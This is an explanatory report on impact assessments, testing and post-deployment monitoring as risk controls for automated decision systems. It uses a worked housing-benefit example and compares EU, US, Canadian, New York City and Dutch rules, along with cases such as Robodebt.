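# Impact assessments and post-deployment monitoring as risk controls for AI systems

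## The controls and what they are meant to achieve

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment, and some of those decisions are wrong. A risk control makes a harm less likely or less severe, or changes who pays for it. Two controls begin before a system handles any real case. In an impact assessment, the organisation examines whom the system may affect and how, and what it will do about those effects. It records the answers and updates them later. In pre-deployment testing, it measures how well the system performs and how it fails. Post-deployment monitoring continues those measurements while the system is in use, and also measures the system's effects on people. Organisations also rely on human review, in which a person examines an individual automated decision and can change it, and on indemnities, which are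 contractual promises by one party to cover another's specified losses.

Governments have begun to make some of these controls compulsory. The EU's AI Act requires assessment, testing and monitoring for uses it classes as high-risk, and a White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21, places comparable duties on US federal agencies for "high-impact" systems.

### The housing-benefit example

Much of the argument about these controls depends on quantities, so a numerical example helps. A hypothetical agency that pays housing benefit buys a system to process claims from a vendor, for €300,000 a year. The system handles 100,000 claims a year and refuses 10,000. Of those refusals, 1,000 are wrong, meaning that the household was entitled to the money, and each wrong refusal costs the household €2,000. All of these figures are assumptions, and I chose round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

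Wrong refusals are 1% of all claims but 10% of refusals, so a vendor could correctly quote the lower figure and a welfare charity the higher one. The households lose a total of €2 million a year (1,000 × €2,000), nearly seven times the vendor's fee. The example leaves out payments to people who were not entitled to them, and any separate cost for an eviction or illness that might follow from missed rent.

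### Likelihood, severity and who pays

EU law defines risk as a "combination" of how probable a harm is and how severe it is (European Commission, *Article 3*). *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) voluntary framework for managing AI risk, which is now under revision, gives nearly the same definition. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. In the example, each claim has a 1% chance of being wrongly refused, and a wrong refusal costs €2,000, so the expected loss is €20 per claim, or the same €2 million as before over 100,000 claims.

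Neither definition requires multiplication, and the product hides how severe each harm is and who suffers it. Suppose a different fault led to only 100 wrong refusals a year, but each cost the household €20,000 because it lost its home. The total would still be €2 million. Most people would want to deal with the evictions first, but an agency that looked only at the total would have no reason to. The agency would also miss a discrimination problem if 800 of the 1,000 wrong refusals affected people with irregular earnings.

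NIST recommends comparing systems that replace or assist human decisions with a human baseline, though it acknowledges that one is hard to construct because people and machines do the work differently. Whether a system has reduced harm can depend on that baseline. If the agency's staff, working without the system, would have wrongly refused 1,500 claims, automation has cut the harm by a third, but if they would have wrongly refused 400, it has more than doubled it.

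The agency could respond to the €2 million risk in any of the four ways that NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists for risks in general: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. Avoiding it would mean not using the system, and accepting it would mean knowingly leaving things as they are. The differences between mitigation, transfer and correcting individual decisions need more explanation.

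Mitigation lowers the likelihood or severity of the harm. Suppose tests before launch show that the system misreads the payslips of people with two employers, which causes 400 of the wrong refusals. If the vendor fixes the fault, wrong refusals fall to 600 and the yearly loss falls to €1.2 million. Or suppose monitoring detects errors early enough for the agency to pay arrears before households run into debt, which cuts the cost of a wrong refusal from €2,000 to €1,500. The yearly loss is then €1.5 million, even though there are still 1,000 wrong refusals. In both cases, the loss falls only if someone acts on the results. If the vendor reads the test results but doesn't fix the payslip fault, the agency still wrongly refuses 1,000 households.

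With an indemnity, the vendor promises to cover what the agency has to pay out over wrong refusals. This makes the agency's finances safer, but the system still refuses the same 1,000 households. A household is not a party to the contract and gets money only if it discovers the error and the agency compensates it. Until then, the agency has no loss to pass on to the vendor. The indemnity may reduce risk indirectly, because a vendor that expects to pay for errors has a reason to prevent them. The strength of that reason depends on the contract's terms.

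Human review on appeal corrects individual decisions. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 households appeal and the reviewers reverse all 300 refusals. The other 700 households still lose a total of €1.4 million, on top of whatever the 300 lost while they waited. The system will make the same errors at the same rate next year unless somebody works out why the appeals succeeded and changes the system. Review before a refusal takes effect could prevent more of the harm, provided the reviewers notice the errors.

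### Providers, deployers and residual risk

EU law divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses the system in its own work. In the example, the vendor is the provider and the agency is the deployer; an agency that built its own system would be both. The claimants, who bear most of the risk, are neither.

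The split matters because neither party has all the information needed to judge the risks. Developers often do not know how customers will use a system, and deployers may not realise that their particular use carries risks the developer never considered, as NIST points out. Laboratory measurements may also differ from what happens in real operation. This is the basic reason for monitoring systems as well as testing them, and NIST has since published a separate report on monitoring deployed systems, AI 800-4. The EU calls the provider's part of this work post-market monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing experience of the system in use to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. The vendor in the example can do little of this alone, because the agency holds all the claims, complaints and appeals.

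Residual risk is the risk that remains after controls are applied. Once the vendor has repaired the payslip fault, the residual risk is 600 wrong refusals and €1.2 million a year. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider of a high-risk system must reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, mitigate those it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The residual risk must then be "judged to be acceptable". The article does not set a numerical threshold or specify who makes that judgement. NIST likewise leaves organisations to set their own tolerance for risk.

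Because an indemnity can transfer risk, it is necessary to ask whose residual risk is being assessed. NIST lists transfer as a response to risk, but the EU's sequence of design, mitigation and information does not include it. An agency with a generous indemnity could have almost no residual risk of its own while 600 households a year went without money they were owed.

### Where the impact assessment came from

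Impact assessments were used in other fields before they were applied to AI. The US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to evaluate how a proposed action would affect the human environment and publish an environmental impact statement. Privacy specialists later adapted the method to personal data, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 made a data protection impact assessment compulsory for high-risk processing. In 2017 the legal scholar Andrew Selbst proposed "algorithmic impact statements" for predictive policing, the use of software to forecast crime.

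In April 2018, four researchers at the AI Now Institute in New York published *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), the proposal that shaped the algorithmic impact assessment. They wanted each public agency to assess its existing and proposed systems for effects on fairness, justice and bias, and to let outside researchers examine the systems over time. The agency would tell the public about a system before acquiring it and invite comments. People could also challenge a poor assessment or a harmful use before an oversight body or in court. The agency would repeat the process regularly, for instance every two years, with a lighter update where little had changed.

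The assessments that Reisman and colleagues proposed differed from data protection assessments mainly in being public. The researchers objected that data protection assessments are not shared with the public, involve no outside researchers and give individuals no way to contest the result. As a warning, they cited New Orleans, where the data analysis company Palantir gave the police its software for free. Because the gift bypassed ordinary purchasing, the system was less visible to the city council. After journalists exposed the arrangement, the mayor's office let the contract expire. They argued that a prior assessment would have brought closer scrutiny, and perhaps rejection, without damaging public trust. This is plausible but cannot now be tested.

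Reisman and colleagues acknowledged that impact statements had "by no means solved" environmental degradation, but said they had made federal agencies more sensitive to environmental values and had informed the public. In *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021) studied assessment practice in five fields: the environment, human rights, privacy, data protection and public finance. They cite research with harsher findings, that the US environmental process eases development projects through and that the World Bank used environmental assessment to "greenwash" damaging ones. They argue that in every field, an assessment creates accountability only if a body outside the project can judge it and demand changes. Reisman and colleagues similarly worried that agencies would treat the assessment as a checkbox, and they proposed the right of challenge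 to address this.

The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect on 1 April 2019, and federal departments had a year to comply. Its assessment tool was the first of its kind in the world, according to Borthwick (2021), in *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. A later version of the directive requires departments to complete an assessment and publish the results before a system goes into production, and to update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The publicity therefore survived, but the format is a questionnaire, which Watkins and colleagues describe as "checklist-style". This is uncomfortably close to what the 2018 authors had feared. The EU has since added its own variant in Article 27 of the AI Act, which requires certain deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights.

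### Less harm, compliance and public trust

Supporters of assessment, testing and monitoring claim that these controls reduce harm, help organisations obey the law and earn public trust. Officials tend to group such aims together. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a notice to senior officials, lists transparency, accountability, protection against harm and fairness in a single sentence. The aims need to be separated because a control can achieve one and fail at another, and because each requires different evidence.

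One aim of these controls is to reduce harm. Canada's original directive, for example, had the stated objective of reducing risks to Canadians and to federal institutions. Evidence that a control achieves this would be fewer or milder wrong decisions in agencies that use it than in otherwise similar agencies that don't. Failing that, it would be some evidence if an assessment found a fault, the agency fixed it, and errors then fell. The number of assessments that agencies have completed does not show whether the control reduces harm.

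Even measuring the error rate directly is hard. Suppose the housing agency has experts make a fresh decision on a random sample of 400 refusals each year. If 10% of all refusals are wrong, the experts should find about 40 errors, but chance could easily put the estimated rate anywhere between 7% and 13%. A control that cut the true rate from 10% to 8% would spare 200 households a year from a wrong refusal, but comparing one year's sample with the next would probably not reveal the improvement.

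On compliance, the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* presents the directive as a way to help departments follow principles of administrative law such as legality and procedural fairness. A completed form shows only that the department met the duty to complete it. It would be more informative to know whether regulators and courts accept the records as proof that an organisation met its other duties, and whether decisions made with assessed systems survive legal challenge more often. Even this would not show that harm had fallen, because an agency could satisfy every procedural duty and still wrongly refuse 1,000 households.

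The claim about trust goes back to Reisman and colleagues, who called early disclosure "a strong foundation for building public trust". Researchers could test it by surveying people who have seen a published assessment and similar people who have not, or by studying claimants' behaviour, such as whether they apply at all. A rise in trust is not always a good sign. If the housing agency published that one refusal in ten was wrong, trust ought to fall, then recover as the agency made fewer errors. If trust rises while the error rate stays the same, that suggests the publication has promoted the system without improving it.

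In 2021, Watkins and colleagues found a lack of empirical evidence on how, or even whether, algorithmic impact assessments would work to govern these systems. They also warned that an "impact" in an assessment is a stand-in for a harm and can come to differ from what people suffer. In the housing case, the assessment might record the impact as a refusal rate, when the harm is that a family cannot pay its rent.

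### The EU timetable

It will be some time before anyone can learn from European experience with compulsory controls. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026 and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The new dates depend on whether a system has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as decisions on public benefits, or is part of a product that already falls under EU safety law.

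| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on post-market monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for Annex III high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The legislators had practical reasons. The technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that were to supervise the rules. According to the implementation timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the European standards bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. The first harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. The delay matters to providers because the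 law presumes that a system that conforms to such a standard meets the corresponding requirements. Without a standard, providers have to work out for themselves what will satisfy a regulator.

If the housing agency's system first enters service after 2 December 2027, the duties apply from the first day. If it is already running by then and its design does not change significantly, the vendor and the agency have until 2 August 2030 to comply. During those extra 32 months, the system would wrongly refuse about 2,700 households at its assumed rate, costing them about €5.3 million. The agency can test and monitor the system sooner, and data protection law already applies to it.

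## Deciding which systems need an assessment

An agency like the one in the housing-benefit example probably uses software for dozens of other jobs, from filtering spam to booking meeting rooms. Assessing all of it would waste time, so governments that require assessments also need a rule for choosing which systems to assess. The EU lists sensitive uses and allows exceptions. US federal policy is based on how much a decision depends on the system's output, and Canada gives each system a score. The organisation that sells or uses the system usually applies the rule itself, and it can save itself work by deciding that no assessment is needed.

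### The EU's list of uses

The AI Act is essentially a product safety law, with stricter requirements for riskier systems, as Smuha (2025) explains in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. It bans a few practices, and its Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The entry on essential services includes systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for benefits, so the housing-benefit system is on the list.

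Article 6 allows a provider to treat a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must do one of four things: carry out a narrow procedural task, improve finished human work, detect departures from past decision patterns without replacing human judgement, or prepare material for an assessment. The exception never covers systems that profile people by automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as their finances or behaviour. A product that sorted claimants' uploads into payslips and leases could qualify, but one that estimated each claimant's income and recommended refusals almost certainly could not, even if an officer signed every refusal letter.

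With a list, a provider can usually tell from a product's purpose whether it is covered. But a harmful use that nobody thought of is not covered until someone adds it to the list. The exceptions also depend on the provider's own judgement. The provider must document its reasoning before it sells the system, and regulators can ask to see the document.

### The "principal basis" test

The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memorandum M-25-21, defines AI as high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action that has legal force or other important consequences, for example for someone's civil rights, health or access to housing. The memorandum also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact when they meet the principal-basis condition. One category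 covers decisions on benefits and access to public housing, along with the detection of fraud against government services.

An official who thinks that a use in one of these categories is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the decision. The agency must also publish a summary of the reasons. For high-impact uses, it must do at least the following:

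- test the system before deployment, using expected real-world outcomes
- complete an impact assessment, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system
- monitor performance and adverse effects
- train and assess the staff who operate the system
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- offer affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
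- give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate.

The chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular system, but only after concluding in writing that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision, must recertify each waiver every year and must report it to the budget office within 30 days. The agency also publishes a summary of each waiver. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the officer certifies them, but agencies must still apply the practices where practicable. If any other high-impact use does not comply, the agency must stop using the AI function.

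The word "principal" is hard to apply. According to the memorandum, a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. But AI can also contribute to an important decision without being a principal basis for it, so agencies have to decide how much influence counts as a principal basis.

### What agencies did by the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help staff review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had retired four other uses or moved them back to the pre-deployment stage.

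NASA told the reporters that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its own inventory listed the monitoring procedures and independent review as incomplete.

Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this for both of its deployed high-impact uses, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did the same for a records management system, and its one remaining deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements. These reclassifications may well have been right, since a general office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But they also removed the duties just as those duties fell due, and an outsider would need to see the reasoning to tell whether an agency was correcting a mistake or avoiding the requirements.

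The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services did not answer FedScoop or post updated inventories. Homeland Security had been in a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. It had one of the most controversial high-impact uses, Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to confirm people's identity by photographing them and matching them against a database.

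In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, interpreted "principal basis" in a way that would exclude many more systems. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) describes OPM's advice that AI for evaluating applicants is generally not high-impact, although M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening among the uses presumed to be high-impact. OPM reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work supplies a separate justification for the decision. OPM officials thought that agencies had been too cautious.

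Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool could strongly influence who gets a job and still be exempt from the safeguards. I think the objection is right. The personnel office's argument holds only if the official's review is independent, and an agency that has classified the tool as not high-impact has no duty under M-25-21 to check whether it is. If officers in the housing agency approved the system's refusals after a quick look, the agency could use the same reasoning to classify the system as not high-impact, while 1,000 households a year still lost money.

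In April, the Small Business Administration was among the agencies that had identified no high-impact uses. In September, its inspector general reported that it had no process for identifying them, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The inspector general singled out a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans, which was missing from the agency's inventory. Managers maintained that the pilot was not high-impact, even though it could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and fraud detection is on the presumed list. The agency accepted all six of the report's recommendations, including one to improve how it identifies high-impact uses.

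### Canada's points score

Canada's directive starts with a broader scope. It covers systems that make or support an administrative decision at any stage, even if an officer makes the final decision, and the Government of Canada includes pilots that affect real clients. Veterans Affairs Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026), for example, covers a tool that only summarises the files of people applying for disability benefits. A similar tool would probably need no assessment under the US personnel office's reasoning.

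Once a system is within scope, a questionnaire determines how strict the duties are. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes 65 questions that measure risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 that measure mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk score, as a percentage of its maximum, places the system in one of four levels: Level I up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV above 75%.

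The table applies this to the housing-benefit system, using questions from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). The details of the system are assumptions. The scores are too, because the Secretariat's guidance gives the maximum score for each area but not the value of each answer.

| Area | Maximum | Assumed score | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
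| Project | 22 | 13 | Serves disadvantaged groups; fraudsters may target it |
| System | 17 | 8 | A private vendor built and configured it |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 | The method is a trade secret and hard to explain |
| Decision | 8 | 1 | Housing benefits fall under one category, social assistance |
| Impact | 52 | 32 | Full automation; a wrong refusal can cause lasting hardship |
| Data | 55 | 30 | Personal data from several sources, including scanned payslips |
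| Total | 169 | 93 | |

A score of 93 is 55% of the maximum, which puts the system at Level III, "high impact". Under the version of the directive that took effect in April 2023, at least one outside expert had to review a Level III system, the department's most senior official had to approve it, and a person had to make the final decision. A claimant also had to receive an explanation with any refusal. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a set of proposed revisions, kept all four requirements.

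Mitigation can lower a system's level. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of 77) may deduct 15% from its risk score. The housing agency's score would fall from 93 to 79, or 47%, and the system would drop to Level II. It would still need expert review, but it could refuse claims without a person making the decision.

The agency would save money if it didn't need a human to decide each claim. If an officer needed ten minutes for each of the 100,000 claims, the agency would need about ten full-time officers, and at €50,000 each they would cost more than the vendor's fee. A deduction gives departments a reason to adopt safeguards, but it can also remove the requirement for a human decision because of safeguards that serve another purpose, such as protecting privacy.

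The Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. For risk questions, however, it can understate the risk, so a department that knows little about its vendor's system could get a lower rating than one that has investigated it.

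Much also depends on judgement. One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a tool to reduce a backlog in unemployment insurance. The department answered that clients were not "particularly vulnerable" and that the stakes were not very high, and both answers scored zero. Many people waiting for unemployment payments would surely disagree. Another unemployment insurance tool, which helps to recalculate claims, scored 30 points and was rated Level I, which required neither expert review nor notice to clients. Both assessments used older versions of the questionnaire. But Canada publishes the answers, so critics can dispute them.

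### When employers decide for themselves

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers decide for themselves whether their automated hiring tools are in scope, and they do not have to publish or even record a decision that a tool is out of scope. The law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers who use covered tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions, and the city's rules interpret this narrowly. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors.

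For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such tool, or decided that theirs did not count. The researchers called this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell which explanation applies. Interviews by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues for *Auditing Work* (2024) suggest that much of it arose because most companies considered their tools exempt after industry lobbying narrowed the definition of covered tools.

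Enforcement did little to settle the matter. The New York State Comptroller's audit of December 2025 found that the city department responsible for the law had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had looked at 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Complaints are a weak check on these tools because a rejected candidate may never learn that one was used.

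### Robodebt and the limits of defining AI

All these employers at least considered a tool's influence. Some screens exclude a system before considering its influence, because of the technology it uses. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why that is dangerous. From 2015 to 2019, the government used a simple calculation to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

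Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so they appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights without work. The government then left people to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years earlier. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed debts of at least A$1.73 billion against about 433,000 people.

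The averaging followed a fixed rule written by people. M-25-21 excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", so a US agency could run the same calculation without any of the minimum practices. The EU's definition of AI likewise excludes software that only executes rules written by people. Screening for AI would therefore miss the scheme in both places, though other laws would still apply.

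Canada's directive might have required an assessment of the scheme. It covers rule-based systems that replace or assist human judgement, and the scheme replaced an officer's inquiries into what someone had actually earned with averaging. But the Government of Canada exempts automated calculations and straightforward criteria set out in law. The scheme's central defect was that averaging was illegal, and a department that wrongly believed the law allowed it could have used that exemption. The directive also doesn't cover the Canada Revenue Agency, the country's tax authority.

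Even a compulsory assessment might not have stopped Robodebt. The scheme went ahead even though government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with social security law. But an assessment that outsiders could read would have made the warning harder to ignore.

### How wide the scope should be

The main reason to keep the scope narrow is time. Suppose the housing agency has 40 automated systems, five of which affect claims, and a full assessment takes 30 working days. Assessing all 40 would take 1,200 working days, or more than five people working for a year, while assessing only the five would take 150. Staff who are assessing the meeting-room software can give less attention to the system that refuses people housing benefit, and they may come to treat every assessment as paperwork.

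This is a good argument for excluding the meeting-room software, but a much weaker one for letting a project team exclude its own system without explanation, because the team saves the work and other people bear the risk. If an assessment led the vendor to fix the payslip fault described earlier, claimants would gain €800,000 a year, while the agency would have spent 30 days of staff time and might see little of the benefit apart from fewer appeals.

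A short screen of every system that affects decisions about people, whatever its technology, would avoid most of the work of assessing them all in full. At half a day each, screening all 40 would take 20 days. The agency would publish its reasons for each exclusion, and someone outside the project could reverse it. Canada comes closest to this, although its scoring shifts some of the temptation from declaring a system out of scope to assigning it a lower impact level. M-25-21 has suitable procedures for the categories it presumes to be high-impact, but it depends on agencies listing their systems first, and the Small Business Administration's fraud pilot was not on the list.

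## Carrying out an impact assessment

Once an agency has found that a system needs an assessment, it has to work out whom the system could harm, and what to do about it, before the system receives its first real claim. Article 27 of the AI Act covers much of this work. From 2 December 2027, it will apply to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use high-risk AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* includes areas such as social services and housing among public services, so the duty would still apply if the housing agency handed its claims to a contractor.

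### The six elements of Article 27

The table summarizes the six elements that an assessment must contain, based on RGPD's online copy of the article, *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*. The housing agency's answers are assumptions.

| Element | What the deployer must describe | The housing agency's answer |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The processes in which it will use the system | The system reads payslips and leases, then approves or refuses each claim |
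| (b) | How long and how often it will use the system | Every working day for three years, for 100,000 claims a year |
| (c) | The people and groups likely to be affected | Claimants and their families, especially those with irregular pay or two employers |
| (d) | The specific risks of harm to those people | Wrong refusals, which lead to missed rent |
| (e) | Human oversight | Officers decide the claims that the system handles badly |
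| (f) | What it will do if the harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints | Pay arrears within ten days of a successful complaint; suspend automatic refusals if errors rise |

The Commission's AI Office published a draft template on 16 November 2026, with input from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. The draft follows the six elements and comes with a notice on who must carry out an assessment and when, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office has invited deployers to try the draft on one of their systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and send the completed form to their market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act.

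The six elements require a deployer to describe the risks, but Article 27 does not require it to rate them on a scale, compare the system with alternatives, or record who decided to go ahead and why. The agency could complete all six without considering whether to use the system at all, so a careful agency would add these steps itself.

### Describing the decision and the people affected

The description should start with the decision rather than the software. In the housing agency's case, a household uploads its documents, the system calculates the household's income, and the household receives a letter approving or refusing its claim. Following a claim from start to finish can reveal, before any testing, harms that a technical description would miss. For example, if rent is due on the first of each month and an appeal takes eight weeks, a household that wins its appeal will usually have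 missed two rent payments by then.

The stated purpose needs enough detail for someone to check later whether the system achieved it. "Modernising the service" is too vague, whereas "Deciding 90% of claims within five days, with no more wrong refusals than officers made last year" commits the agency to two measurements.

The people affected include more than the claimants, since children lose their home when their parents do. The assessors should also compare the people the system will judge with the people in the provider's training and test data. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, describe a case where this comparison would have revealed a gap. Their organisation, Eticas, audited a Latin American government's system that scored 3.9 million children to find those at risk. The developers had left 16- and 17-year-olds, and children without parental information,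 out of both training and testing, but the system still scored them every month.

Article 27 lets a deployer rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases, including one by the provider. Reusing an assessment makes sense for facts about the software, but the provider may know very little about the people affected by a new use. For example, a provider that has sold the same product to a tax office may not know much about tenants who are two weeks from eviction.

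### Rating the harms

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers a method for research projects that apply for EU funding. Mantelero designed it to fit the AI Act, but it is not official EU guidance. Assessors rate the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). They consider how likely and severe the harm is, how many people are exposed to it and how hard it is to remedy. They don't turn the ratings into numbers or average them across rights, so a low risk to privacy cannot offset a high risk of eviction.

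The housing agency can use the same approach. Suppose people with two employers make 4,000 of the 100,000 claims, and the vendor's tests have revealed the payslip fault, which would lead to 400 of those claims being wrongly refused each year. The agency might record the harm as follows, with ratings and details that are again assumed.

| Entry | What the agency writes |
|---|---|
| People affected | Claimants with two employers (4,000 claims a year) |
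| What goes wrong | The system misreads their payslips, overstates their income and refuses the claim |
| Harm | Missed rent, debt and possible loss of the home |
| Likelihood | High: one in ten of these claims |
| Reach | Medium: 400 households a year |
| Severity | High: €2,000 on average, and far more for a family that is evicted |
| Difficulty of repair | High: the agency can pay arrears but cannot undo an eviction |
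| Overall rating | High |
| Measure | Officers decide these claims until the vendor repairs the fault and a new test confirms the repair |
| Expected result | 40 wrong refusals a year, costing households €80,000 |
| Person responsible | The head of claims, who can suspend automatic refusals |
| Review | After three months, and before any software update |

Across all claims, the chance of a wrong refusal is 1%, but for people with two employers the payslip fault alone makes it 10%. An agency that knew only the average might well have rated the likelihood of this harm as low.

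The measure is also cheap, at about €20,000. At ten minutes each, 4,000 claims would take one officer less than half a year. If the officers wrongly refuse 1% of these claims, the households' loss falls from €800,000 to €80,000.

Whether one in ten counts as "high" or "very high" is a matter of judgement, so the agency should record its reasons. It should also describe a worst case. According to the Open Government Partnership's *Public Webinars* page, a guide from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil liberties organisation, encourages deployers to plan for worst cases as well as typical ones. For the housing agency, the worst case might be a software update that spreads the payslip fault to everyone who changes jobs during the year.

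Some of the material may already exist in the agency's data protection assessment. Since July 2026, deployers have been able to refer to that document or copy the relevant parts of it, under an amendment in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Reusing the material saves work but can narrow the inquiry. Rijo reports that Mantelero's guide warns that data protection assessments in practice pay limited attention to other rights. A data protection officer might check that the agency stores payslips securely and has a legal basis for reading them, without considering what happens to a family after a refusal. Data protection assessments are also the kind that public bodies do most often. The Dutch government's public register of algorithms records about 500 impact assessments, of which 304 concern data protection, according to the Open Government Partnership. Combining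 a data protection assessment with a fundamental rights assessment can still produce a long document. A Catalan template for doing so, DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, is 64 pages long.

### Alternatives, measures and the decision

Next, the agency needs to compare the system with other ways of doing the work. In the example, ten officers at €50,000 each could decide every claim without the system. How many claims they would wrongly refuse is uncertain, so the table includes both earlier assumptions, 1,500 and 400.

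| Option | Yearly cost to the agency | Wrong refusals | Loss to households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the system as supplied | €300,000 | 1,000 | €2 million |
| Use the system, but officers decide two-employer claims | €320,000 | 640 | €1.28 million |
| Officers decide everything (weaker record) | €500,000 | 1,500 | €3 million |
| Officers decide everything (stronger record) | €500,000 | 400 | €0.8 million |

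If the officers have the stronger record, doing without the system would cost the agency €180,000 a year more than the second option but save households €480,000. An agency that has never measured its officers' errors cannot tell which record they have, so it should measure those errors before the officers move to other jobs.

Each measure should respond to a particular harm. Staff training is a common promise, but it does nothing about a payslip fault in claims that no employee sees. Each measure also needs a named person with the authority to carry it out. If the head of claims is supposed to suspend automatic refusals but only the IT director can change the settings, the refusals may continue for weeks while households miss rent payments.

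The person who signs the assessment should decide whether to approve the system, approve it with conditions, postpone it or reject it. That person must be senior enough to reject a project that a minister has already announced.

Under Article 27, the agency must then update the assessment if it considers that any of the six elements has changed. The article sets no interval for updates, so an agency that does not look for changes may never find a reason to update. The housing agency could partly solve this problem by reviewing the assessment after three months and then every year, and also before each software update or change in the benefit rules. Jonathan MacDonald, who directs responsible AI at Canada's Treasury Board Secretariat, told an Open Government Partnership webinar in February 2026 that a single assessment is not enough, because the tools change after they enter use.

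### The Dutch and international methods

The Dutch Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA, or IAMA in Dutch) gives more attention to the decision to use an algorithm. Utrecht University developed it for the interior ministry in 2021 as a set of questions for people from different professions to discuss together. In the original version, the group first discusses why the organisation wants an algorithm, then the data and how the algorithm works, then how staff will use its output. Finally, the group identifies the fundamental rights at stake and considers whether the benefits justify interfering with them and whether a less intrusive method would do.

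The housing agency's assessment might involve a manager, a lawyer, a data scientist and a claims officer. The claims officer might mention that people with two jobs often get one payslip weekly and the other monthly. The data scientist could then check whether the system can handle that. Neither would be likely to find the problem if they filled in a form on their own.

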